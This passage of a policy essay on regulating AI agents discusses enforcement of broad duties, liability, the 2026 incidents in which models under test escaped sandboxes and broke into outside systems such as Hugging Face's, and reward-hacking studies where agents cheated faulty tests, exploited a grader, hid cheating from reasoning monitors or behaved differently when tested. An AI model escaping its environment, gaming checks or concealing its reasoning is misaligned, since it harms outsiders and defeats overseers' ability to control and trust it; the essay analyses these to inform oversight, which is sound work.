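The FSA later changed its mind, and cases resting only on principles rose from 30% of its enforcement actions in 2006/07 to 44% in 2007/08. Black explains that a regulator might want such cases because it has no other basis for a case against a firm that obeys all the detailed rules but defeats their purpose.

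The figures show that a regulator can take enforcement action based on broad duties alone, but not that the firms had fair warning, since a firm may settle to avoid publicity even if it still thinks it read the rule correctly. The FSA's tougher approach didn't spread to its supervision of banks' financial soundness, so it did little about the risks that led to the 2007–08 crisis.

How much warning a firm needs before it is fined depends on what it did. A debt collector already knows that it must not threaten people with prison. But suppose its AI agent finds that people pay soonest if it phones them six times a week. Whether this is unfair is a matter of judgement, and the company could reasonably complain that nobody had warned it. The regulator could fine the company for any threats immediately, but publish its view on the calls first and fine only firms that keep phoning that often.

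The FSA also confirmed some guidance written by the industry. A firm could defend itself by showing that it had followed the guidance, but the FSA would not use a departure from the guidance against it. This gives firms warning without making every detail a rule.

Many operators of agents will instead complain that they understood the duty but didn't know what the agent would do. More precise wording of the duty wouldn't have helped them.

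### "The AI did it"

Regulators have shown little sympathy for this complaint so far. Reed and colleagues report that the Dutch data protection authority rejected the tax authority's excuse that the model was poorly understood, and that a parliamentary inquiry backed the rejection. They describe a similar outcome for Clearview AI, which collected over three billion images of faces. The French, British, Italian and Greek data protection authorities held the company responsible for gathering and indexing the images, although software did both automatically.

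Neither system was an agent, and each did what its owner intended. Clearview's software collected faces, and the Dutch system scored benefit applicants, even if its owner didn't understand the scores. The harm came from the assigned job itself, so deciding to use either system was close to deciding to do the harmful thing. The debt collector's position is more sympathetic, because its agent came up with the threats itself and the company may even have told it not to mislead anyone.

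The law on agents is less settled. According to Reed and colleagues, the FCA's earlier publications suggested that it would be unlikely to accept autonomy as a defence, but the Mills Review left the matter to future reform of liability. They also point out that people's responsibility for the human agents they appoint or the machines they use depends on what they could foresee and which precautions they took. Operators could therefore revive the autonomy defence in a stronger form by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did.

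Whether that argument succeeds will depend on how precisely a company must be able to foresee its agent's behaviour. Although nobody could have predicted the debt agent's exact words, it was easy to predict that an agent told to maximise payments might put pressure on people. Reed and colleagues argue that operators must use technical means to restrict what an agent can do, because reviewing its decisions afterwards is not enough. On that view, a company that let its agent improvise legal warnings instead of limiting it to approved ones would have a weak defence.

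For contracts, Reed and colleagues cite a simpler rule from a United Nations model law. It makes the user of an automated system responsible for the system's transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A shop would have to honour its agent's steep discounts, but probably not an offer to give away a games console.

### Managers who answer in person

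British financial regulators also pursue individuals, which helps when a firm is too poor to pay. In May 2008 the FSA fined the chief executive of Land of Leather, a furniture chain, £14,000 for allowing untrained staff to sell payment protection insurance. According to Black, this was the FSA's first fine against the chief executive of a publicly quoted firm. The company paid £210,000. Under the 2010 policy, the FSA could base an individual's fine on up to 40% of their pay from the job in question, and in serious cases of market abuse the starting point was at least £100,000.

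Since 2016 the Senior Managers regime has formalised this personal responsibility, first at banks and now at most financial firms. Each senior manager is responsible for defined areas. If the firm breaks the rules in one of those areas, the FCA can penalise the manager, but it has to prove that the manager failed to take steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken.

Letting an untested agent phone debtors is much like letting untrained staff sell insurance, and the regime could deal with a manager who does either. It is harder to judge a manager who tested the agent carefully before a model update changed its behaviour.

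Mills found that no firm wanted to change the regime's model of accountability, and concluded that the regime still applies. But Mills expects accountability to become harder to trace as people move from using AI as a tool, to approving each action it has prepared, to only observing while it acts within agreed limits. Models that change over time and dependence on outside suppliers make tracing harder still. In a passage quoted by Reed and colleagues, Mills warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible, or that the responsible person may lack "meaningful human control".

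Senior managers have never controlled everything, though. The head of lending at a bank doesn't approve each loan, and the regime requires only reasonable steps. For a manager who oversees a debt collection agent, these might include testing it after every update, listening to a sample of calls and being able to stop it. But nobody has yet settled what is reasonable, so the FCA could struggle to prove that a manager did too little. Managers also have a personal reason to avoid discovering problems they would then have to fix.

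### The incentive not to look

Firms, like their managers, have an incentive not to monitor closely. Reed and colleagues explain that a firm that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance, while a firm that monitors closely loses this excuse and has to intervene. Records made to comply with one set of rules may also help to prove breaches of others. For example, if checks required by the FCA reveal that a bank's agent is biased, the records may be evidence of breaches of data protection law and the AI Act.

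Regulators can reduce this problem by giving credit for self-reporting, and they can use the deterrence sum to work out how much. A large company that stays silent faces a one in five chance of a £50 million fine, an average of £10 million. A company that reports itself pays for certain, so it will come forward only if its fine is below £10 million, a discount of more than 80%. Even with a discount this large, the expected penalty for causing the harm hardly changes, and the regulator finds out sooner. For the company worth £20 million, the fine would have to be below £4 million. The enforcement policy of the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, says firms can expect it to take self-reporting into account, which is much vaguer than a fixed discount.

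Credit for reporting helps only once the company knows about the breach. To make the company look for breaches, the regulator needs to impose a separate duty to monitor. Breaches of that duty are much easier to detect, because an inspector can ask for last month's recordings and soon learn whether they exist. If an inspector would notice missing recordings nine times out of ten, a £5 million fine for not keeping them has an expected cost of £4.5 million. The smaller company would then do better to keep the recordings, find the threats and report them, which would cost it less than £4 million.

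The AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems include a duty to look. Such a duty also needs a minimum standard. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that a company gains by doing its risk assessments badly or not at all if it has to report only what they reveal and the law sets no minimum for them. They suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody suffers for having looked. This would help regulators learn about risks, but they couldn't use an anonymous report to punish anyone.

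### The 2026 testing incidents

In July 2026 several AI companies' models turned out to have entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities in an environment meant to have no internet access, but the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

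The news prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. By then it had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

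Anthropic detected its incidents only because a competitor had disclosed one. It had monitored some high-risk tests, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. OpenAI had more warning, but according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), its own technical report found that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

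#### Who was responsible

Anthropic had run its tests in an environment belonging to an outside partner, Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the environment connected to the internet, although the model had been told it wasn't. Anthropic didn't try to blame the AI, and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

Anthropic's explanation of the cause changed. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developer intends. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both weak operational security and the models' behavior. It said the models were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task and may have explained away evidence that the systems were real.

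Under an outcome-based rule such as "a model under test must not enter outside systems", the cause doesn't affect whether a breach occurred, and the companies' own accounts would be enough to prove one. But the cause matters a lot for correction, because sealing the test environment better doesn't make a model less reckless. Closing one gap may not be enough. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI had already shut down a channel that its agents used to share results, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days.

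Anthropic also hired METR to investigate independently. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it.

#### Whether any law applied

OpenAI probably did not have to report the Hugging Face breach to anyone. Arnold and Llerena examine the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The breach may not meet that test, and a company might need a long investigation to find out. The test is badly designed, because a report is supposed to start such an investigation.

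The incidents came just before 2 August, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. By early September it had sent its first requests for information to developers it did not name, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

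*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient. The Commission's requests to leading developers cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question is whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

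Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues that the duty to report serious incidents applies only to models already on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for that breach was never on the market. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal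 research. The exemption would be harder to invoke for any model that was already on the market when the company tested it, so the Commission may have to establish when each model was tested and when it went on the market.

The exemption makes sense for experiments that can harm only the laboratory, but these tests harmed outsiders. Küsters points out that the most demanding tests must take place before release, and that independent aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones. A rule that specified the required result, such as keeping models under test out of other people's systems, could apply from the first test without dictating how companies do their research.

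#### What the companies could pay

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, which would be €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion. According to a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, it can fine a company for refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation of a model. The Commission might therefore be able to penalise obstruction even if it lost the argument about testing.

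Punishing companies for what they disclose could discourage further disclosures. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information already attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A lower fine would encourage companies to report more than this assurance does.

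If the Commission gives credit for disclosure, the deterrence sum implies that Anthropic should get a larger discount than OpenAI, because others were less likely to discover Anthropic's incidents. Hugging Face had already detected and announced its breach when OpenAI came forward, so an investigation might have found the source anyway. Anthropic reported incidents that at least two of its three victims had missed.

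## How firms and agents satisfy a test without meeting its purpose

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. With the answers, they could have scored well without solving any of the problems. Regulated firms can do something similar when a regulator judges them by a score.

Suppose an energy supplier has to resolve 90% of its customers' complaints within three days. The regulator can't investigate every complaint, so it counts those that the supplier's records show as closed. The supplier's AI agent can raise this figure by correcting people's bills, but also by closing complaints it hasn't dealt with or by asking so many questions that customers give up.

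Gaming like this is possible when the regulator rewards a proxy, the firm can choose its methods, and some methods improve the proxy without improving the outcome. An outcome-based rule always lets the firm choose its methods. Unlike unintentional measurement error, gaming tends to get worse as more depends on the score.

The cheapest ways to pass a test often do nothing for its purpose. Suppose the supplier gets 100,000 complaints a year and resolves 80% of them in time. Resolving another 10,000 at £20 each would cost £200,000, while having the agent mark them as closed without resolving them would cost almost nothing. If the regulator detects false closures one time in five, the fine has to exceed £1 million before resolving the complaints is cheaper.

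### Volkswagen

In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its limits on nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that from the 2007 model year the limits were more than 90% lower than before, and diesel cars had to meet the same standard as petrol ones. Carmakers could choose how to comply. But tuning a diesel engine for better fuel economy increases its nitrogen oxide emissions, so a carmaker could offer a more attractive car by weakening the emissions controls.

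Carmakers had to certify that their cars met the limits, which the EPA checked with standard laboratory tests. They also had to test some cars again after production. The EPA itself tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

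Volkswagen installed software that turned a car's emissions controls fully on during a test and weakened them in normal driving. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution.

According to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, the tests that exposed this were meant to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, not to find fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, knew that European diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, so it wanted to test American versions. It gave West Virginia University about $69,000 for the work, just over a third of the proposed budget, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

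In spring 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable emissions-testing equipment to two diesel Volkswagens and a diesel BMW and drove them around California. They took one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW met the standard, so it was possible for a diesel to do so.

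The researchers submitted their report in May 2014. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and offered to recall the cars. It did not admit the truth to California's air regulator until September 2015, after the regulators had demanded an explanation. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA warned all carmakers in a letter to expect extra tests under any conditions a car might reasonably meet in normal use (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). Carmakers would also have to supply production vehicles on request. The letter cited existing regulations, so the EPA apparently already had these powers. It had good reason to use them earlier, since it had been catching manufacturers with defeat devices since the 1970s and had accused Volkswagen itself in 1973. In Europe, a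 working group was already adding on-road tests to the approval process by October 2014 (ICCT, 2014).

### Coglianese's criticism

Coglianese argues in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) that an outcome-based rule can be only as good as the regulator's ability to monitor outcomes. A firm that is free to choose how it meets a pollution rule can find a cheaper way to cut pollution, but it can also find a way to pass the test without cutting pollution.

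In the 1990s, the EPA tested American truck engines in a laboratory at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, describe how manufacturers programmed engines to pass the test, then switch to a more fuel-efficient but dirtier mode after a long stretch of highway driving. The engines emitted more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers denied installing defeat devices and settled for $83 million.

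Firms can also defeat a rule's purpose without cheating. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese explains that the first American standard for child-resistant medicine bottles tested only whether children could open them. Companies complied, but many adults also struggled with the bottles and left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early airbags passed a crash test that used a dummy the size of an average man, but then killed children and smaller adults in minor accidents. The makers had optimised for the regulator's test, which left out smaller people.

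These cases show that outcome-based rules can fail badly, but not how often they do, because Coglianese chose cases that went wrong. Coglianese also accepts that other kinds of rule can be gamed. A carmaker required to install a particular filter could also write software that switches it off. The cases are therefore a good reason to spend more on checking, but a weak reason to prefer prescriptive rules.

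### Targets in English hospitals

English health care gives a better idea of how common gaming is. From 2001 the government published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services, based largely on numerical targets. Managers whose organisations did badly risked being publicly shamed and dismissed. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compared the reported results with evidence from inspectors, auditors and patients.

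The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10%, 16% and 22% of patients on the waiting list, respectively, had been waiting more than a year.

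Some of the reported improvement wasn't real. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. Some hospitals made patients queue in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover, and at least 25 patients lost their sight as a result.

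Patient surveys suggest that the official figures were too high. In 2004/05 those figures showed 96% of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the survey figure was up from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that emergency departments did get faster.

Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data. *A new economics of public services*, which draws on British and New Zealand experience, concludes that well-designed targets were effective. This is compatible with the evidence of gaming, because a target can shorten most people's wait and still harm the eye patients it leaves out.

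### Whether broad duties are harder to game

Black argues that a precisely defined target is as open to gaming as a detailed rule, while qualitative outcomes such as acting "fairly" or "with integrity" are "far harder to game". In the complaints example, closing an unresolved complaint helps the energy supplier meet a 90% target, but it doesn't help it show that it treated the customer fairly.

The hospital studies support what Black writes about targets, but she gives no comparable evidence about broad duties. When firms offered the FSA satisfaction scores as proof of fair treatment, they gamed the evidence instead of the rule. The FSA could still reject the scores because its rule required fairness, whereas it would have had to accept them if the rule had set a target for satisfaction.

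Broad duties may be applied less consistently. In about one in eight homes in the Australian nursing-home study, the rating for a "homelike" environment depended on who visited. That is tolerable if a bad rating leads to a conversation about improvements, but it would be hard to defend if the rating led to a £1 million fine. Even that level of agreement took training and discussion, which a regulator of AI agents would have to pay for.

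An employee can try to be fair without a numerical definition of fairness, but an operator that wants to monitor thousands of an AI agent's conversations will probably have another AI model score them. The agent may then learn to get high scores without treating customers fairly, for example by apologising warmly while refusing every refund. Under the broad duty, the supplier can't use a high score as a defence, but it still has to find out that the score is wrong.

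A regulator can therefore use numbers to decide where to look and a broad duty to decide what counts as a breach.

### Closing loopholes

Regulators usually close a loophole by adding detail. After the airbag deaths, American regulators required tests with dummies of different sizes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* describes a similar change for trucks. Emissions controls cool down and work poorly when a truck idles or carries a light load. The federal test didn't cover those conditions, so regulators developed a separate "low-load" test.

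The energy regulator could end up with a long list of such additions. It might first decide that a complaint doesn't count as resolved if the customer reopens it within 30 days. The supplier then makes complaints hard to reopen, so the regulator requires every closing message to include a link for reopening the complaint. The supplier puts the link below four paragraphs of small print, so the regulator specifies its size and position. After a few more rounds, the regulator has designed much of the supplier's complaints system, and the outcome-based rule has become a prescriptive one.

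Some additions take away more freedom than others. A low-load test leaves a manufacturer free to decide how to build an engine, while a rule about links restricts how the supplier writes its messages. A regulator that wants to keep the advantages of an outcome-based rule should therefore test more situations before it adds design requirements.

But firms can still exploit whatever a fixed list of situations leaves out. In its 2015 letter, the EPA instead reserved the right to test cars in any normal conditions, without listing them. One sentence like that can close many loopholes, but it also means carmakers can't know in advance exactly what they will have to pass. That burden is small for a company whose controls work in all normal driving and much larger for one that has tuned its cars to the test.

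### How operators can game a test

An operator that can choose its own tests can simply repeat them until it gets a good result. Suppose a substandard agent has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the operator runs ten such tests and submits only the best one, the chance of a pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The operator could also choose easy cases for the test. An agent that handles complaints will do much better on wrong addresses than on disputed meter readings. If the operator also chooses and pays the tester, it has even more influence over the result.

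A firm could also submit a different system for testing from the one it plans to use. The energy supplier might test its agent with an expensive model and a person approving each reply, then switch to a cheaper model and remove the person. Hospitals did much the same when they brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government measured emergency waits.

A narrow description of the agent's use can also hide failures. If a supplier says its agent handles only billing questions, the supplier can leave out a conversation where the agent gave dangerous advice about a gas leak. Similarly, the eight-minute target for English ambulance services applied only to life-threatening calls, and the share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

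None of this has to be dishonest. A supplier may switch models because the old one became too expensive, or may not have expected anyone to ask a billing agent about gas. The regulator should look at what the operator knew before treating such a gap as gaming.

### When nobody intends the gaming

An agent can game a measure even when its operator wants it to comply. AI researchers call this reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on it with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass all the tests. The instructions prohibited tailoring the program to the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing code that returned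 the wrong answer the test required.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33% cheated in the first round, even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. After Vaid added this sentence to the instructions of lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams after it was removed from theirs. An operator that tells its agent how the regulator will measure success may therefore encourage gaming without meaning to.

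Cheating then spread through the shared record. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped but did not stop the spread. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

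These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Vaid made every problem impossible to pass honestly, planted the first cheat in most experiments, and used a single OpenAI model for about four fifths of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so the choice of model matters a lot. But regulated firms sometimes face impossible targets too. If a complaint needs an engineer's visit and no engineer is free for a week, the supplier's agent can meet a three-day target only by closing the complaint before the engineer visits.

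Google DeepMind saw similar behaviour in a group of AI agents doing mathematics. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the company's account of 100 agents working together on 71 open problems. In just under an hour they correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader and shared it with the others, and within 27 minutes the group had got the remaining 34 marked as solved, so the score alone would have suggested that they had solved all 71.

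Penalising gaming can teach a model to hide it. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who trained coding agents with a monitor that read their reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

An agent might also behave better whenever it detects a test. Volkswagen needed engineers to write its defeat device, but an AI model could distinguish tests from real use by itself, using clues such as invented names or unusually tidy cases. If a complaints agent failed once in 10,000 cases in tests and once in 100 in real use, no number of test runs would reveal the higher rate.

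It is also dangerous for an agent to mistake real systems for part of a test, as Anthropic's models may have done in the 2026 hacking incidents. Nobody knows whether the models would have held back if they had recognised the systems as real, but a regulator should not assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as outside it.

### Which countermeasures work

Undisclosed tests work best against operators, who can't prepare an agent for questions they haven't seen. Bevan and Hood suggest that regulators publish how they choose their checks but keep the details unpredictable, much as drivers may know where speed cameras are but not which are switched on. The energy regulator could describe the kinds of complaint it will send, keep the actual complaints secret and replace them regularly.

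Such tests would also catch many of the cheats in Vaid's experiments, since a program written to return one expected answer will usually fail on a new question. Vaid recommends accepting agents' work only after it passes hidden tests, although none of the experiments tried this. But hiding tests wouldn't help against a model that can recognise tests in general, because the model would behave well in the hidden ones too.

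Checks in real use address gaming by both operators and agents, because there is no separate test to prepare for or recognise. The West Virginia researchers exposed Volkswagen this way with three cars. The energy regulator could phone 200 customers whose complaints the agent had closed. If the supplier reported resolving 95% of complaints but only 70% of these customers said theirs had been resolved, the 25-point gap would far exceed the margin of error of about six points. But a sample of 200 would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 cases.

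Comparing the tested and deployed versions is meant to catch operators that submit one system and use another. The supplier would register the agent's model, instructions, tools and permissions, and an inspector would check that the deployed agent still matched the register. The register should also include how many agents work together and what they can see of each other's work, because Vaid's results suggest that an agent that rarely cheats alone may cheat most of the time in a team. But this comparison would not have exposed Volkswagen, whose cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. It would also miss a model that recognises tests, because the tested and deployed models would be identical.

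An anti-avoidance clause prohibits a firm from defeating the purpose of a test, even if the firm passes it. One such clause, the Clean Air Act's ban on defeat devices, allowed the authorities to punish Volkswagen although its cars had passed. But the ban didn't reveal the fraud. A clause that required proof of intent also wouldn't help much against gaming by agents, because the operator may not have intended the gaming. Vaid's instructions to the agents contained a similar prohibition, and most of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat ignored it.

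A more useful clause for agents would prohibit an operator from relying on a score that it has reason to believe is false. The energy supplier would then have to correct its figures once it learned that its agent was closing unresolved complaints, even if nobody had told the agent to do so. The regulator would also have to require the supplier to phone a sample of customers itself, so that it could not avoid this duty by not checking.

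## How regulators and verifiers are captured by the firms they check

A regulator that can tell when a score is false may still choose to accept it. Volkswagen deceived its regulators, but an industry can also win them over. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. It can affect both public officials and the private verifiers that check compliance for a regulator, a firm or an insurer.

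Suppose a home insurer uses an AI agent to settle claims for storm damage, and a rule requires insurers to settle claims fairly. The agent offers most customers 70% of their repair costs, payable the same day, and most of them accept. An official reviews the agent and decides its offers are fair. The official may be right, since some people would rather have less money sooner, but capture could also explain the decision.

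In capture by material interest, the official may hope for a job with the insurer, or a private verifier may want the insurer to renew its contract. In capture by shared outlook, nobody gains anything improper, but the official now finds it obvious that customers value speed after hearing insurers say it so often. In capture by dependence on the industry's knowledge, the official is open-minded but has to rely on the insurer to explain how the agent calculates its offers, because only the insurer knows.

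| Type of capture | Evidence that would show it | What else could explain the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Material interest | Verifiers pass more of the firms that hire them than of similar firms assigned to them at random | Firms that choose a verifier early may be better run |
| Shared outlook | Officials with nothing to gain repeat the industry's arguments and dismiss the same quality of evidence from consumers | The industry may be right |
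| Dependence on knowledge | Decisions change once the regulator has its own data or experts | The data may be new to the industry too |

Incompetence and understaffing can lead to the same decision as capture. But an incompetent official should sometimes err against the insurer, while a captured one errs mostly in its favour. Understaffing should reduce the number of reviews without making each one more lenient. The causes can overlap, because an industry that wants weak supervision may lobby to keep the regulator's budget small.

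### From writing the rule to interpreting it

A prescriptive rule might require insurers to offer at least 95% of an independent repair estimate. Insurers who disliked it would have to fight it while the regulator was drafting it, usually in a public consultation, and anyone could read the final rule. They have much less reason to fight a rule that requires them to "settle claims fairly", because it costs them nothing until somebody decides whether an offer of 70% of the estimate is fair. Supervisors and verifiers decide that later, in meetings and reports that customers don't see.

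The regulator can't avoid this risk by refusing to talk to firms, because it has to work out with them what a broad duty means. Insurers will attend all of these discussions, probably without any customer who lost £2,000.

### London before 2008

In February 2009 Lord Turner, the new chairman of the FSA, told MPs how the regulator had come to supervise banks so lightly. Black summarises his account as a combination of the economic belief that markets correct themselves and firms are best placed to manage their own risks, and the political belief that regulation should be "light touch". Turner recalled that politicians of both main parties had asked the FSA why it was so intrusive, but never whether it was looking closely enough at banks' business models. Black writes that the worst offence the regulator could commit in that climate was to make London lose business. The FSA therefore checked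 that banks had the right structures and reporting lines, and left their strategy to their managers.

The FSA treated firms that sold to the public differently. Its Treating Customers Fairly programme required them to test their own sales staff with mystery shoppers and to produce evidence of fair treatment at every stage, from designing a product to dealing with customers after the sale. Black explains the contrast partly by politics, since retail customers are voters and had suffered a long series of mis-selling scandals. There was also no fierce international competition for retail business, whereas a large bank could move its trading to New York.

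This contrast is the best evidence that incompetence wasn't the only cause. The same regulator applied the same eleven Principles in both areas, so neither broad wording nor a general lack of ability explains why it was strict in only one. Resources don't fully explain it either. Before the crisis the FSA put roughly 60% of its resources into supervising conduct and 40% into supervising financial soundness, and afterwards it reversed the split, so the shortage on the banking side was partly its own choice. Incompetence did play some part, since the FSA's monitoring of the bank Northern Rock fell short even of its own plans.

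Most of this capture seems to have come from a shared outlook. According to Turner, independent economists also believed that markets corrected themselves, so the banks didn't have to bribe anyone. The threat to move business abroad added material pressure, mainly through politicians. Turner's testimony needs some caution because a new chairman has reason to blame the mood of earlier years, but Black's comparison of retail and wholesale supervision doesn't depend on his testimony.

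Regulators face similar pressure now. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes how the British government removed the head of its competition regulator in January 2025 for paying too little attention to growth. In October 2025 the Treasury criticised regulators for hiding behind rules that limit their discretion. Yoo welcomes the new emphasis on AI's benefits, and regulators can be too cautious. But a regulator with wide discretion under a government that wants growth is what London had before the 2008 financial crisis.

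### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and regulated the safety of their rigs. On 20 April 2010, a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster concluded in its 2011 report, *Deep Water*, that raising revenue had become the dominant aim of the Minerals Management Service (MMS). An official who delayed drilling for safety reasons also delayed payments to the government, though the money didn't go to MMS staff.

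Some staff benefited from the industry more directly. A 2008 report by the department's Inspector General described royalty programme staff accepting gifts from oil companies. A second report, in May 2010, found that inspectors in the Lake Charles office in Louisiana had also accepted gifts, and that one had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job there. The office's manager told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry," an unusually frank sign that the office shared the industry's outlook.

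This evidence doesn't prove that gifts caused the blowout, because the Lake Charles findings mostly concerned earlier years and a different office oversaw BP's well. A lack of resources is at least as good an explanation. MMS had fewer than 60 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, so it would have missed a lot even without corruption. The commission also found that its staff lacked the training and expertise for deepwater drilling.

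The agency's dependence on the industry's knowledge is easier to connect to the accident. Many of its safety rules incorporated standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, which is also the industry's main lobby group. The commission thought this dual role had undermined the whole federal regulatory system. MMS rules did not require the pressure test that was supposed to show whether the well was sealed. The crew ran the test but misread the result. The industry had also resisted the agency's attempts to make safety management programmes compulsory.

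MMS relied mostly on prescriptive rules, so this case supports the usual reply to the worry that broad rules invite capture, which is that an industry can also capture a detailed rulebook by writing it. A broad duty might have been better in one respect, since an operator with a duty to keep its well under control can't excuse itself by saying that no rule required a particular test. But the same inspectors would still have had to judge whether BP was meeting that duty.

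After the disaster, the government split MMS so that separate bodies collected revenue, leased the seabed and enforced safety. Britain had already moved offshore safety out of its energy department after Piper Alpha. A split like this removes a conflict of interest, but it doesn't fix the shortage of engineers.

### Leaky homes in New Zealand

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 introduced a performance-based national building code. Exterior walls had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, and the parts holding up a building generally had to last 50 years. Builders could choose the designs and materials. Either the local council or a private certifier could check the work, and the certifiers competed for customers.

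During the 1990s many New Zealand builders put smooth, plaster-like cladding directly over timber frames, often on houses without eaves to keep rain off the walls. Standards also began to allow untreated timber. Water got behind the cladding, couldn't drain away and rotted the frames. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. The estimate ranged from 22,000 to 89,000 homes because rot behind an intact wall is hard to detect.

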